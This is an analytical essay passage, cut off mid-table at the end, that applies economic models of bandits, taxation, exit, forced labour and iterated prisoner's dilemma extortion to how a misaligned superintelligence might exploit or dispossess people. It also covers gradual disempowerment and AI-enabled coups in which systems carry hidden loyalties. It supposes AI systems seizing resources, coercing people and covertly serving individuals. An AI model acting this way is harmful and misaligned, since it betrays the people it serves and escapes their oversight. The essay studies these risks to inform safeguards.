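When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took control of the mines, taxed the bags of ore leaving them and protected the miners. This happened mainly near airstrips, since traders flew the ore out. When the price of gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the miners' earnings. They could not find the gold to tax it, so they sold permits to work in the mines and taxed the food markets. Doubling the US price of coltan raised an index of taxation, control and protection at the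 mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the price of gold raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

These results support Olson's claim that bandits settle where there is enough to tax. But the bandits often used violence to settle. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 for gold areas.

The evidence that people benefited is more mixed. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia ruled a village and 0.32 higher when army units did, but it was no higher under groups with outside loyalties. Armed groups may have picked villages that were about to prosper anyway, so he also looked at a 2003 peace agreement that made many of the groups leave. Militias still appeared to help, while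 the main outside group had no clear effect.

All these groups taxed people, so wanting to collect more tax in future was apparently not enough to make them leave their subjects better off. Households considered village militias legitimate in 75% of cases and outside groups in only 17%, and nearly all village militia members shared the village chief's ethnicity. A misaligned ASI would be more like the outside groups. However, the study compares villages that had a settled armed group with all villages that didn't, including some that were fairly peaceful. The outside groups could therefore have been no better than having no ruler and still much better than constant raids.

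*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) studied the opposite change. When a Congolese military operation made it impossible for rebels to collect taxes, the rebels plundered people's assets instead. They were still strong enough to steal, and they no longer had future taxes to protect by holding back. A partial defeat of a dominant AI might have the same effect, for example if it lost its regular income but kept the means to use force.

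### A misaligned ASI as a tax collector

Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to an ASI that wants zinc for its paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. In his model, people can neither punish it nor get away. In each period it can buy the zinc, tax people or steal everything. Buying is never its best choice, because taxing brings in more. If it steals, it gets S at once but only s in each later period, because people no longer have much reason to produce. If it taxes, it gets T in every period. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the ASI taxes when

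δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted amount it would lose next period by ruining people, and the right side is what it gains today by taking everything.

In the tax example, people who expected a tax of one half produced 50 units and paid 25, so S is 50 and T is 25. If a seizure would leave people producing only 5 units for the ASI to take in each later period, it will tax them as long as its discount factor is at least 25/45, or about 0.56. With a factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 250 units and stealing only 95. Thompson concludes that a patient ASI would be a rational autocrat, and that even if it enslaved people, it would provide food, health care and education as far as these increased what it could take from them. He also suggests that it might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule, to encourage people to invest. As with Olson's autocrats, people would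 have to believe that it couldn't change the schedule.

The behavior of Olson's rulers depended on how long they expected to stay in control, which can be much shorter than a lifetime. Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan, but these reasons seem insufficient. Suppose an ASI values next period's payoff at 0.95 of today's but also has a 45% chance of losing control before then, perhaps to a rival or to its own successor. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.52, which is low enough that it will steal.

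An ASI that can invest what it takes also has a reason to take it sooner. If it could double its resources every period, one unit now would be worth two units next period, so it would act as if its discount factor were 0.5, even if it didn't care when it achieved its goals. Even a very patient ASI might therefore behave like a roving bandit early in a period of rapid growth, when it could use seized energy or metal to build more machines.

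Some researchers have proposed giving AIs short-term preferences so that they will be less inclined to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson argues from his model that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that is already powerful will take everything at once. This is right for an AI that is already dominant, but an AI usually has to make long-term investments to become dominant, and one that cares only about the present has less reason to make them. Short-sightedness could thus make a takeover less likely but worse if it happened, so its value depends on how much it reduces the chance of a takeover.

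His broadest claim is that total confiscation requires three failures at once: people can't impose credible penalties, they can't leave for a rival ASI, and the ASI is impatient. He adds that even an ASI with no long-term stake might pay people in advance if they refused to produce a surplus otherwise. The three failures are not independent. If they were, and each had a 30% chance, all three would occur together less than 3% of the time. But the threat to leave and the ASI's patience both protect people because the ASI has a use for their output, so both protections would fail together if it had none.

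### When the resources are worth more without the people

Thompson assumes that the ASI gets little from people's resources once it has ruined them. He doesn't model an ASI that can put their land, energy and metal to another use, but his inequality is easy to adapt. Suppose those resources would yield V in each later period without the people. Seizing them is then worth S + δV/(1 − δ), and the ASI will hold back only if

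T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δV

The right side is a weighted average of the immediate haul and the later yield, and a more patient ASI puts more weight on the later yield. With S at 50 and T at 25, as before, the required patience rises quickly as V increases.

| Yield per period without people (V) | Discount factor needed for the ASI to hold back |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.96 |
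| 25 or more | No amount of patience is enough |

If V is 40, for example, the ASI gains by seizing the resources whatever its discount factor. In this case, patience makes things worse for people, because a patient ASI gives more weight to the 15 extra units it would get in every later period. Its total gain is 40 units with a discount factor of 0.5 and 160 with a factor of 0.9.

The ruler would give up at most that gain to get rid of people. At a factor of 0.9, it would leave them in place only if it would lose more than 160 units to resistance or rebuilding, which is over six times what it collects in taxes each year.

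Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to conquer another tribe or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. Surveys of early ethnographic accounts support this, with slavery almost absent among the simplest societies and common among more advanced agricultural ones. Low output saved people from slavery, but it also meant that a conqueror who wanted their hunting grounds had no reason to keep them alive.

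Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep people useful, but an AI can gain from trade and still gain more by taking the resources, as in the hamburger example. AI could also make people more productive. If better tools doubled their output, T would rise to 50 and S to 100, and an ASI with a V of 40 would hold back if its discount factor were at least 0.83. Higher productivity helps only as long as a person with the tools produces more than the tools would alone with the same resources. AI may raise both T and V for a time, but people are safe under this limit only while T stays above V, which the model does not guarantee.

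### The intelligence curse

The dominant agent in these calculations could also be a government or a group of companies that owns the AI. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful people will lose their reason to invest in everyone else once AI can do everyone else's work. They base the argument on states whose rulers get their revenue from oil or minerals, and so need neither a healthy and educated workforce nor much of its consent. If AI provided most of a government's revenue or a company's output, the leaders would be in the same position, but in every industry at once.

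Olson's rule about public goods shows how this would happen. Suppose a government takes 40% of national income and could spend 10 units on schools. If the schooling raises income by 50, the government gets back 20 and builds the schools even if it cares only about revenue. If AI does most of the work and schooling raises income by only 15, the government gets back 6 and would build the schools only if it cared about the pupils or needed their parents' votes.

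Companies benefit from customers only through what those customers can give in return. If most people had nothing to offer that the owners of AI wanted, the owners could trade with one another and lose very little. The common argument that companies would not let everyone else become poor, because they need customers, therefore depends on most people still having something the owners want.

In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument beyond governments and companies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they depended on people to work, fight, administer, create and buy. As AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure to serve their interests weakens, even if no AI rebels and no one plans the result. Each change can also speed up the others. For instance, companies that no longer need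 workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that depends on taxes from those companies has less reason to refuse.

This differs from Thompson's scenario because no single dominant agent has to choose to harm anyone. Competition may be enough to cause the harm, since a company or country that kept using people after AI became cheaper would fall behind. A weak point in the argument is that people would presumably have capable AI too, and could use it to understand what was happening and organise against it. That would help if it came early enough and the AI served its users faithfully, but much less once people had lost the money, votes or bargaining power needed to act on good advice.

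### Oil states and Norway

Researchers still disagree about whether natural resources make governments worse. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One of his explanations was that oil income lets governments tax people lightly, so people demand less of them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries may differ from others in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make countries more authoritarian.

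Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only around the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil income that had gone mostly to foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on who gets the money. By the same reasoning, AI income spread over many owners would be less dangerous than the same income going to one government or company.

Congo provides evidence on a smaller scale. Sánchez de la Sierra found that when coltan became more valuable, armed groups dismantled the tax offices and courts they had been running in villages near coltan mines. They could collect what they wanted from the bags of ore, and they put less effort into governing the people. When gold rose in value, they couldn't tax it directly, and they built up their tax administration. These were the same kinds of groups in the same region, so the contrast is more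 informative than comparisons between countries like Norway and Saudi Arabia. Price changes still shifted what groups did when he compared each armed organisation only with itself.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the curse. It found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. The state saves much of the income in a public fund, and a budget rule aims to limit annual withdrawals to roughly the fund's expected return. Drago and Laine's argument therefore can't be that leaders always neglect people they don't need for revenue. Pensioners are another counterexample. Most have stopped working, but rich democracies still spend heavily on them, partly because they vote.

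But Norway had elections, courts and a capable civil service long before it had oil. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in 2006 that resource wealth was associated with slow growth mainly in countries with weak institutions. Oil also replaced only some of the Norwegian government's tax revenue, and the government still needed Norwegians to do nearly all the work outside the oil industry, staff its ministries and serve in its army.

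Norway is good evidence that people can keep control of a windfall if they have strong institutions before it arrives. People could apply the same policy to AI by owning shares in AI companies, or by having the state tax those companies and pay everyone a dividend. Norway is weaker evidence that such arrangements would last if people were no longer needed to enforce them.

### Seizing power with fewer people

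Leaders have depended on other people for force as well as revenue. Someone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will follow orders, officials who will keep the state running and a population that won't bring the country to a halt. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which might persist as those systems helped build later ones and as armies adopted them. Or a few people could get sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

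Olson argues that people don't overthrow an autocrat merely because they would be better off without him, since each person bears the full risk of rebelling and gets only a tiny part of the benefit. In his view, democracy tends to emerge when several groups are too evenly matched for any one of them to rule alone. His main example is England after its civil wars, where the rival groups settled for a parliament that included them all and courts that none of them controlled. If one group gained a large enough lead in AI, it could end such a balance.

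The Forethought researchers propose that AI companies and governments forbid systems loyal to individuals, have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful ones. These measures could work while armies and ministries still rely mainly on people, who can refuse illegal orders and report what they see. A sudden seizure of power is also harder because armed forces tend to adopt new technology slowly and rivals with their own AI could resist a coup. But neither obstacle would help much if one group's lead grew quickly or if its rivals had unknowingly adopted systems with the same hidden loyalty.

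Leaders who took power this way might still treat people better than a misaligned ASI would, since they would have families, friends and perhaps some concern for their country. But they would lack Olson's reason for restraint. If AI supplied both their income and their army, they could lose the population's output and its obedience without becoming poorer or less secure.

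## Leaving, and refusing to produce

People who can leave don't have to rely on a ruler's foresight alone. In the running example, the weaker party could get 40 units elsewhere, so the dominant agent can take at most 60 of the 100. Each additional unit the weaker party could get elsewhere lowers that maximum by one, even if the weaker party never leaves.

How much people would have if they left often depends on how much another ruler would take. Suppose the weaker party could also produce 100 units a year in a neighbour's territory, but would lose the equivalent of 10 units a year by moving. If the neighbour takes 50, the weaker party would have 40 there. A neighbour that wants more subjects can offer to take less. If hosting the weaker party uses up 5 units of the neighbour's resources a year, the neighbour can take as little as 5 without losing anything, which would leave the weaker party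 with 85. The dominant agent could then take at most 15 before the weaker party would be better off leaving.

### Competing for subjects

This idea comes from *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956), which is about American towns. Tiebout argued that people reveal which public services they want by moving to the town whose taxes and services suit them best. He was answering economists who thought a government can't find out how much people value public services, because people will understate their wishes to avoid paying tax. He added that a city manager whose costs were high compared with those of similar towns would soon be out of a job.

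Tiebout's argument assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't need to live near a job. He imagined them living on dividends. It also assumes that towns below their best size try to attract newcomers, because more residents lower the average cost of services, while towns at their best size try to stay there. In his example, a town with a 500-yard beach has room for 13,000 people, and anyone else who wants to live there has to settle for another town. An ASI with no use for more people would be like a town already at its best size.

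Thompson applies the idea to several equally strong ASIs that each control an area. Each can rob the people in its own area but not its rivals, and people can't punish any of them. In each period, the local ASI can buy the zinc it wants, steal all of it or skim (take little enough that people stay). People see what it did and decide whether to move part of their zinc production to a rival. If the ASI ever steals, they leave for good. This threat is credible because the rival takes less than a thief would.

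The ASI will skim rather than seize everything if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where T is its income from skimming, S is what it gets by seizing everything, and s is what it can still get each period from whatever people could not take with them when they left. The same condition applies to taxing people who are trapped, except that after a theft they produce less instead of leaving to produce for someone else.

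Suppose the local ASI could seize all 100 units at once, people have enough hidden away to survive a move, and the ASI would get 10 units a year after they left. The table shows how patient the ASI would have to be to prefer skimming to seizing everything.

| What people could have with a rival | Most the local ASI can skim | Discount factor needed for it to skim |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 0.44 |
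| 70 | 30 | 0.78 |
| 85 | 15 | 0.94 |

A better offer from a rival reduces what a patient local ASI can take, but it also makes a seizure more tempting, because the local ASI has less future income to lose. Strong competition could therefore be dangerous for people who keep a lot of wealth within the local ASI's reach. Thompson's model doesn't include this effect because it treats the three payoffs as fixed.

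### When leaving doesn't help

Thompson acknowledges that exit fails if people can't flee, if the ASIs collude or if one of them is far stronger than the rest. An agreement not to accept each other's people would be enough collusion, even without a shared plan to rob anyone. Similarly, Southern US states once penalised employers who hired away one another's workers.

Leaving also doesn't help if rival ASIs would take just as much. Thompson assumes that a rival would take less, for example because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. But ASIs built in similar ways might want similar things. If every ASI took 80 units, people who moved would be left with 20 minus the cost of moving, so they would do better to stay.

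Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, give a formula for this. A worker who escapes from one coercive employer has a probability γ of ending up with another, who will inflict harm g if the worker escapes again. If a free worker gets ũ, the prospect of escaping is worth

ū = ũ − γg / (1 − γ)

before subtracting the harm that the first employer inflicts. With ũ at 40 and g at 10, escape is worth 30 when half of all escapes lead to another coercive employer. When four in five do, it is worth nothing, because a runaway can expect to go through four more escapes before reaching freedom. One decent ruler is therefore of little use to people who are unlikely to reach it.

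Some assets can't be moved, so leaving mainly protects what people can take with them, such as skills and some kinds of savings. A local ASI that could get as much from the land without people would lose nothing by driving them away. An ASI could also follow people by copying itself to wherever they went, unless a rival there could keep it out.

Finally, a strong party may spend a lot to stop weaker ones from leaving. In many of Britain's Caribbean sugar colonies, at least half of the former slaves left the plantations within months of becoming free in 1838, and wages jumped. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) describes how planters then used the legislatures, courts and police, which they controlled, to stop people from farming on their own, including by evicting and jailing squatters. By 1848 wages had fallen back to their level before emancipation.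 In Barbados and Antigua, planters owned almost all the land, so former slaves had little choice but to stay.

By 1913, sugar was worth a quarter of what it had been in 1838. This should have lowered wages by reducing demand for workers, and wages did fall by 24% in colonies where sugar remained dominant. Where the sugar industry collapsed, however, wages rose by 20% and the share of people in jail fell by 53%. Dippel and colleagues attribute this to planters there losing the power to keep people from working for themselves. Their results were almost the same when they used only differences due to hurricanes and to how well the land suited sugar, which planters couldn't control. This history supports the idea that outside options raise wages, but it also shows that a legal right to leave may do little for workers while the strong profit from blocking it.

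### Keeping little to steal

People who can neither leave nor fight may still be able to refuse to produce. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes an example from the nineteenth-century trade of west central Africa, drawing on reports by about 20 European travellers. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, went inland from the Angolan coast to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The middlemen controlled the supply of guns, and the villages they visited were mostly unprotected. Villagers rarely travelled far, so refusing to deal with a violent caravan would not have stopped it from coming back.

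Villagers left the rubber in the forest and the ivory on the elephants until someone had paid for it, so caravans had no large stocks to take. A caravan handed over cloth, alcohol or tobacco and then waited months or years for the rubber or ivory. Villagers soon used up what they received, so the caravan couldn't easily take it back. Caravans also had a reason to protect villagers who owed them goods, including from other caravans.

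Leeson notes that travellers rarely mentioned this kind of credit in the first half of the century, when caravans mainly wanted slaves, but often did later, when they wanted ivory, rubber and wax. This fits his explanation, since villagers could leave rubber unharvested but couldn't keep themselves out of the caravans' reach. But most of his sources date from the later period, and credit may also have spread because these goods took a long time to collect.

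Villages whose wealth was in livestock or slaves were more exposed to robbery. They asked peaceful caravans for tribute before trading, which Leeson interprets as a charge to cover losses to violent caravans. If one caravan in five took 20 units from a village by force, the other four would each have to pay 5 units to cover the loss.

### Payment in advance from an ASI

Thompson adapts this model to an ASI that can take from people only once, so it has no interest in their later output. People first decide how much to produce. In the running example, if they produce 100 units, the ASI seizes everything. If they produce only the 20 they need, it can seize those, ignore people and use its resources elsewhere, or pay them in advance for goods they haven't produced yet.

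Suppose it can earn 30 by ignoring them. Alternatively, it can give them 30 now in return for 80 later, a gain of 50. Thompson multiplies the gain from trade, E, by a discount factor β because the goods arrive later, and compares it with the payoff from ignoring people, I. The ASI pays in advance if

β ≥ I/E

In this case, β must be at least 30/50, or 0.6. People then end up with 50 units, the 20 they keep plus the 30 the ASI gives them, instead of the 20 they would have if it ignored them.

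This understates how patient the ASI must be, because it pays immediately but gets the goods later. The deal is worth 80β − 30 to it, which is at least 30 only if β is 0.75 or more. Thompson's ASI has no stake in people's long-run output, but it still has to wait for the delivery, and an ASI that didn't care about the future at all would never pay in advance.

A strong party that pays in advance also has to trust people to deliver. In both Thompson's and Leeson's models, people keep their promises because the strong party would otherwise return and take what little they have. But neither model includes the work of producing the goods. If that work is a greater burden than losing the little they have, people would do better to keep the advance and deliver nothing. Real caravans could seize people as well as goods, though. When one chief couldn't repay a trader, the trader took ten of his men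 and ten goats.

### What refusing to produce depends on

The tactic requires people to survive on very little. Leeson's villagers could still feed themselves while leaving the rubber in the forest. People in a modern city depend on power stations, farms and supply chains that also produce much worth stealing, and they could not run these at subsistence level without severe hardship. They would also have to cut production together, since an ASI could buy from or rob anyone who kept producing.

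Much of what an ASI might want already exists, including metal, chips and power plants. Leeson shows how this weakens the tactic. If the people in the example couldn't avoid having 40 units within the ASI's reach, it would need a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.6 to prefer trading to stealing, on Thompson's way of counting. If they had more than 50 within reach, it would always steal.

The ASI must also need what people could make. If it could earn 45 by getting its zinc elsewhere, it would pay people only if its discount factor were at least 0.9, and if it could earn more than 50, it would never pay them. It might then leave people alone, as Thompson expects, because it could use the energy and attention better elsewhere than in robbing them. That seems reasonable when theft takes substantial effort. But if machines could collect people's last 20 units with almost no effort, the ASI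 could rob them and still pursue its other projects.

The most doubtful premise is that the strong can't force people to work. Leeson's villagers protected wild rubber, among other goods, by leaving it unharvested. Further north, in the Congo Free State, the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, companies forced people to harvest it. Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, describe how Leopold claimed the land and its raw materials in the early 1890s and gave two companies control of huge areas. The companies set rubber quotas for villages and enforced them with their own militias and the colony's army. They killed chiefs who wouldn't cooperate and replaced them with outsiders who would. Historians estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died in Congo between 1880 and 1920.

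The caravans and the companies wanted some of the same goods, and both dealt with poorly armed people. A likely reason they behaved so differently is that a caravan would have had to stay for months to force people to collect rubber, while a company with a monopoly and a permanent militia could do so routinely. Kasai, one of the regions Leeson studied, stayed open to free trade until 1902. The contrast between caravans and companies fits poorly with Olson's argument that people do better under a bandit who settles down. One company had a 30-year contract, so it had a reason to look ahead. But its European agents earned more when they collected more rubber, so they had a reason to care about the current year's harvest even if it ruined later ones.

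### When employers use force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain more generally when employers force people to work. In their model, an employer first invests in "guns", which can mean armed guards, confiscated identity papers or courts that favor the employer. These make refusing the job worse for the worker. If a worker could have 40 elsewhere but would suffer harm worth 5 by refusing, the worker will accept any job worth at least 35. The employer then promises a wage if the work succeeds, and the worker decides how hard to try.

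Threats of harm are more useful to an employer who wants more effort. A worker who tries harder succeeds more often, so the employer pays the wage more often and saves more by using threats to lower it. Suppose threatening g units of harm lowers the wage by g units and costs the employer g²/20 units. The employer will threaten 5 units of harm if the worker succeeds half the time, and 8 if the worker succeeds 80% of the time.

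A better outside option therefore helps workers in two ways. They can demand more, and because the employer must now pay more for effort, it settles for less effort and invests less in guns. If the outside option rises from 40 to 50, the worker gains more than 10. Higher productivity has the opposite effect, because the employer wants more effort and so uses more force. Better tools might give a dominant ASI a reason to keep people alive, as in the previous section, but also a reason to force them to work harder. In Congo, the companies arrived shortly after the invention of the pneumatic tyre had greatly increased demand for rubber.

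Coerced workers can still limit how useful they are to their employer. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, they prefer to learn skills they could use elsewhere, and may even sabotage equipment to make themselves less worth coercing. The economists suggest this may be why slavery has been more common in heavy, low-skilled work than in work that needs care or training. A superintelligent AI that could watch every worker closely would probably find sabotage easier to prevent.

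Their model also helps settle a dispute about what happens when workers are scarce. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity encourages serfdom and slavery, because employers would otherwise have to pay high wages. But in western Europe, serfdom declined after the Black Death killed much of the population. In the model, scarcity raises both the value of what a worker produces and what the worker could earn elsewhere, and coercion increases only if the value of the worker's output rises more.

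Suppose a worker's output is worth 100 and a free worker earns 40. A plague that raises these to 120 and 50 widens the gap from 60 to 70, and employers use more force. If it instead raises them to 120 and 70, the gap narrows to 50 and employers use less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the second case fits western Europe, where serfs could run away to growing towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers were pushing up the price of grain. Landlords there tightened serfdom as the population fell.

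A shortage of workers can also discourage coercion when employers must pay for guards and fences before they know how many workers they will have, because the guards and fences get less use when workers are few. An AI that could watch a million people with the same software it used to watch one would have the opposite incentive.

AI that did the same work as people would have much the same effect as a huge increase in the number of workers. It would lower both the value of what people produce and what they could earn elsewhere. If the value of what they produce fell by more, the model predicts less forced labour. But a dominant agent that stopped forcing people to work because their work was worth so little would also have little reason to pay them for it, and would lose little if they refused.

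## Extortion in repeated dealings

A weaker party that refuses to produce anything cuts off its own income along with the dominant agent's. If the two deal with each other repeatedly, it can instead cooperate after good treatment and hold back after bad. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Long relationships can reward fairness, as many people concluded from this result, but repetition also lets one side impose a lopsided division that the other does best to accept.

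### What repetition allows

The folk theorem in game theory sets the outer limits on how unequal a lasting relationship can be. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) explains that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, any average payoffs the players can reach can be an equilibrium if each player gets more than permanent mutual defection would bring and both care enough about later rounds. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Both are deterred by a threat like the one in grim trigger, a strategy of defecting forever once the other player defects.

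With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the theorem allows a wide range of outcomes. If the stronger player defects in two rounds out of three while the weaker one always cooperates, the stronger averages 4.33 points and the weaker 1. The weaker player's security level is also 1, so any pattern that gives it slightly more can be an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points, can be one too. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium will come about, and an unequal one seems to require some understanding between the players about who may defect and when.

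### Imposing a ratio

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unequal division without any such understanding. Each player's gain is its average score minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection. An extortionate strategy fixes the ratio between the two gains, called the extortion factor, so that the extortioner always gains, say, three times as much as the victim. The victim can still raise its own score by cooperating more, and does best by cooperating every time.

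The extortioner has to remember only the last round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after both cooperated, p₂ after only the extortioner did, p₃ after only the victim did, and p₄ after both defected. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these ways over a long game.

Press and Dyson proved their result with determinants, a tool from matrix algebra. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found a simpler proof, which Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets out in a few lines. It starts from the fact that the extortioner can't stop cooperating more often than it starts again, give or take one switch. Over a long game, the two kinds of switch must therefore be equally common:

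(1 − p₁)v₁ + (1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄

The left side is how often the extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting, and the right side is how often it switches back. The victim's choices affect the four shares, but the equation holds whatever the victim does.

The extortioner can choose the probabilities so that this equation gives the ratio it wants. For a factor of 3, it calculates its own gain minus three times the victim's gain in each kind of round.

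| Last round | Extortioner's gain | Victim's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × victim's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It then makes each chance of switching proportional to the number in the fourth column, here by dividing by 26, though any number from 13 up would work. With these probabilities, the equation becomes 4v₁ + 13v₂ = 7v₃, or −4v₁ − 13v₂ + 7v₃ = 0. The left side of the second form is the long-run average of the fourth column. Because this average is zero, the extortioner's average gain must be exactly three times the victim's.

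Against a victim who always cooperates, the extortioner defects in four rounds out of 11 on average. It averages 3.73 points per round and the victim 1.91, which are gains of 2.73 and 0.91 over the 1 point each would get if the victim always defected.

Press and Dyson also proved that remembering more than the last round gives the victim no advantage. They then simulated a victim that knew nothing about the extortioner and made small changes that raised its own score. With an extortion factor of 5, the victim ended up cooperating fully in every run. The simulated extortioner never changed its strategy as the victim learned, so it needed no particular intelligence after choosing that strategy.

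### The ceiling on extortion

Raising the factor increases the extortioner's best score, but by less and less.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's best score | Victim's best score | Victim's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 4.31 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1.00 | 0 |

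The folk theorem gives the same limits of 4.33 points a round for the extortioner and 1 for the victim. Equals would presumably agree on 3 points each, so the extortioner can extract at most 1.33 points a round. The victim can lose more than that, up to 2 points, because the players produce 5 points between them when one exploits the other and 6 when both cooperate.

A very greedy extortioner also takes a risk for little reward. Raising the extortion factor from 10 to 100 gains the extortioner at most 0.19 points, but it cuts the victim's gain from cooperating from 0.31 points to 0.03. At that level, a slight drawback to cooperating, an occasional mistake or a little resentment could end the cooperation.

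This ceiling depends on what the victim gets when cooperation breaks down. If a dominant agent could reduce that payoff from 1 point to 0, for example by seizing what the victim produced on its own, the victim would have reason to accept almost any positive score, and the ceiling would rise to 5.

### Who gives way

Mathematically, either player can adopt the extortion strategy, including the weaker one. If both do, each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, and the only scores that satisfy both are 1 and 1. The outcome therefore depends on who gives way, as it did in Kades's bargaining game between the United States and Native Americans.

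Press and Dyson compare the victim's position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. With a factor of 3, a victim who always defects loses 0.91 points a round, and the extortioner loses 2.73. That may be worthwhile if the extortioner is likely to lower its demand. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and will not reconsider it, the victim loses those points for no gain.

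A victim can also resist extortion by refusing to adapt. *Steering control* shows that against some fixed strategies, which it calls unbending, an extortioner gets its highest score by reducing its factor to 1. In one such strategy, the victim always cooperates after the other player has cooperated, but cooperates with probability only 1/13 after being the only one to cooperate and 2/13 after mutual defection.

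It belongs to one of several families of unbending strategies in that paper, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023). Whenever the two players score below 3 points each, this strategy makes the victim's shortfall from 3 exactly 1.5 times the extortioner's. Combining that rule with the extortioner's own rule gives these scores.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's score | Victim's score |
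|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The extortioner now does better the less it demands. While holding out, the victim gets 1.29 instead of the 1.91 it could get by giving in, so it must be able to bear that loss for longer than the extortioner keeps up its demand. A dominant agent with large reserves would usually have the advantage.

Press and Dyson show that each player can hold the other's average score at any value from 1 to 3, although neither can fix its own. Two players who both understand these strategies could therefore do better by agreeing to hold each other's scores at 3, and neither would gain by cheating. This works only if each can hurt the other, which a much weaker party may be unable to do.

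Once the victim cooperates unconditionally, the extortioner is also tempted to change strategy, because always defecting would earn it 5 points a round instead of 3.73. When Hilbe and colleagues compared extortion with four well-known strategies, they found no equilibrium that included it. Extortion can last between two self-interested players only if the victim can tell when the extortioner takes more than usual and is ready to stop cooperating in response.

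### People against extortionate programs

Press and Dyson assume that the victim cares only about its own score. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people behave this way. Sixty biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds for money, without knowing how long the game would last or that their partner was a program. Half faced an extortionate program, with a factor of 3 or 1.5. The other half faced a generous program, which took the larger share of any loss when the players didn't fully cooperate. The milder generous program used the unbending strategy from the example above. Against every program, people would have earned the most by always cooperating.

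The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the mathematics implies. But people cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous programs. The harsher extortionate program earned 19.2 cents a round, about half of what it would have earned against someone who always cooperated, and the milder one earned 20.8 cents. The generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents.

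Resisting the harsher extortioner by cooperating 10% less reduced a student's own income by 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity. More than half of all participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

Some students may not have worked out what paid best, since the programs acted partly at random. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated, yet people learned to cooperate with those. A habit of returning like for like could also explain much of the difference, even if no student wished to punish the programs. Students were almost four times as likely to cooperate if the program had cooperated in the previous round. The extortionate programs defected in the first round and never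 cooperated after mutual defection, so a student who copied them would have been stuck in mutual defection from the start.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, gave people more time and more information. In their experiment, 256 students played either the harsher extortioner or the more generous of the two generous programs for 60 or 500 rounds. Half of the students knew they were playing a computer.

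| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
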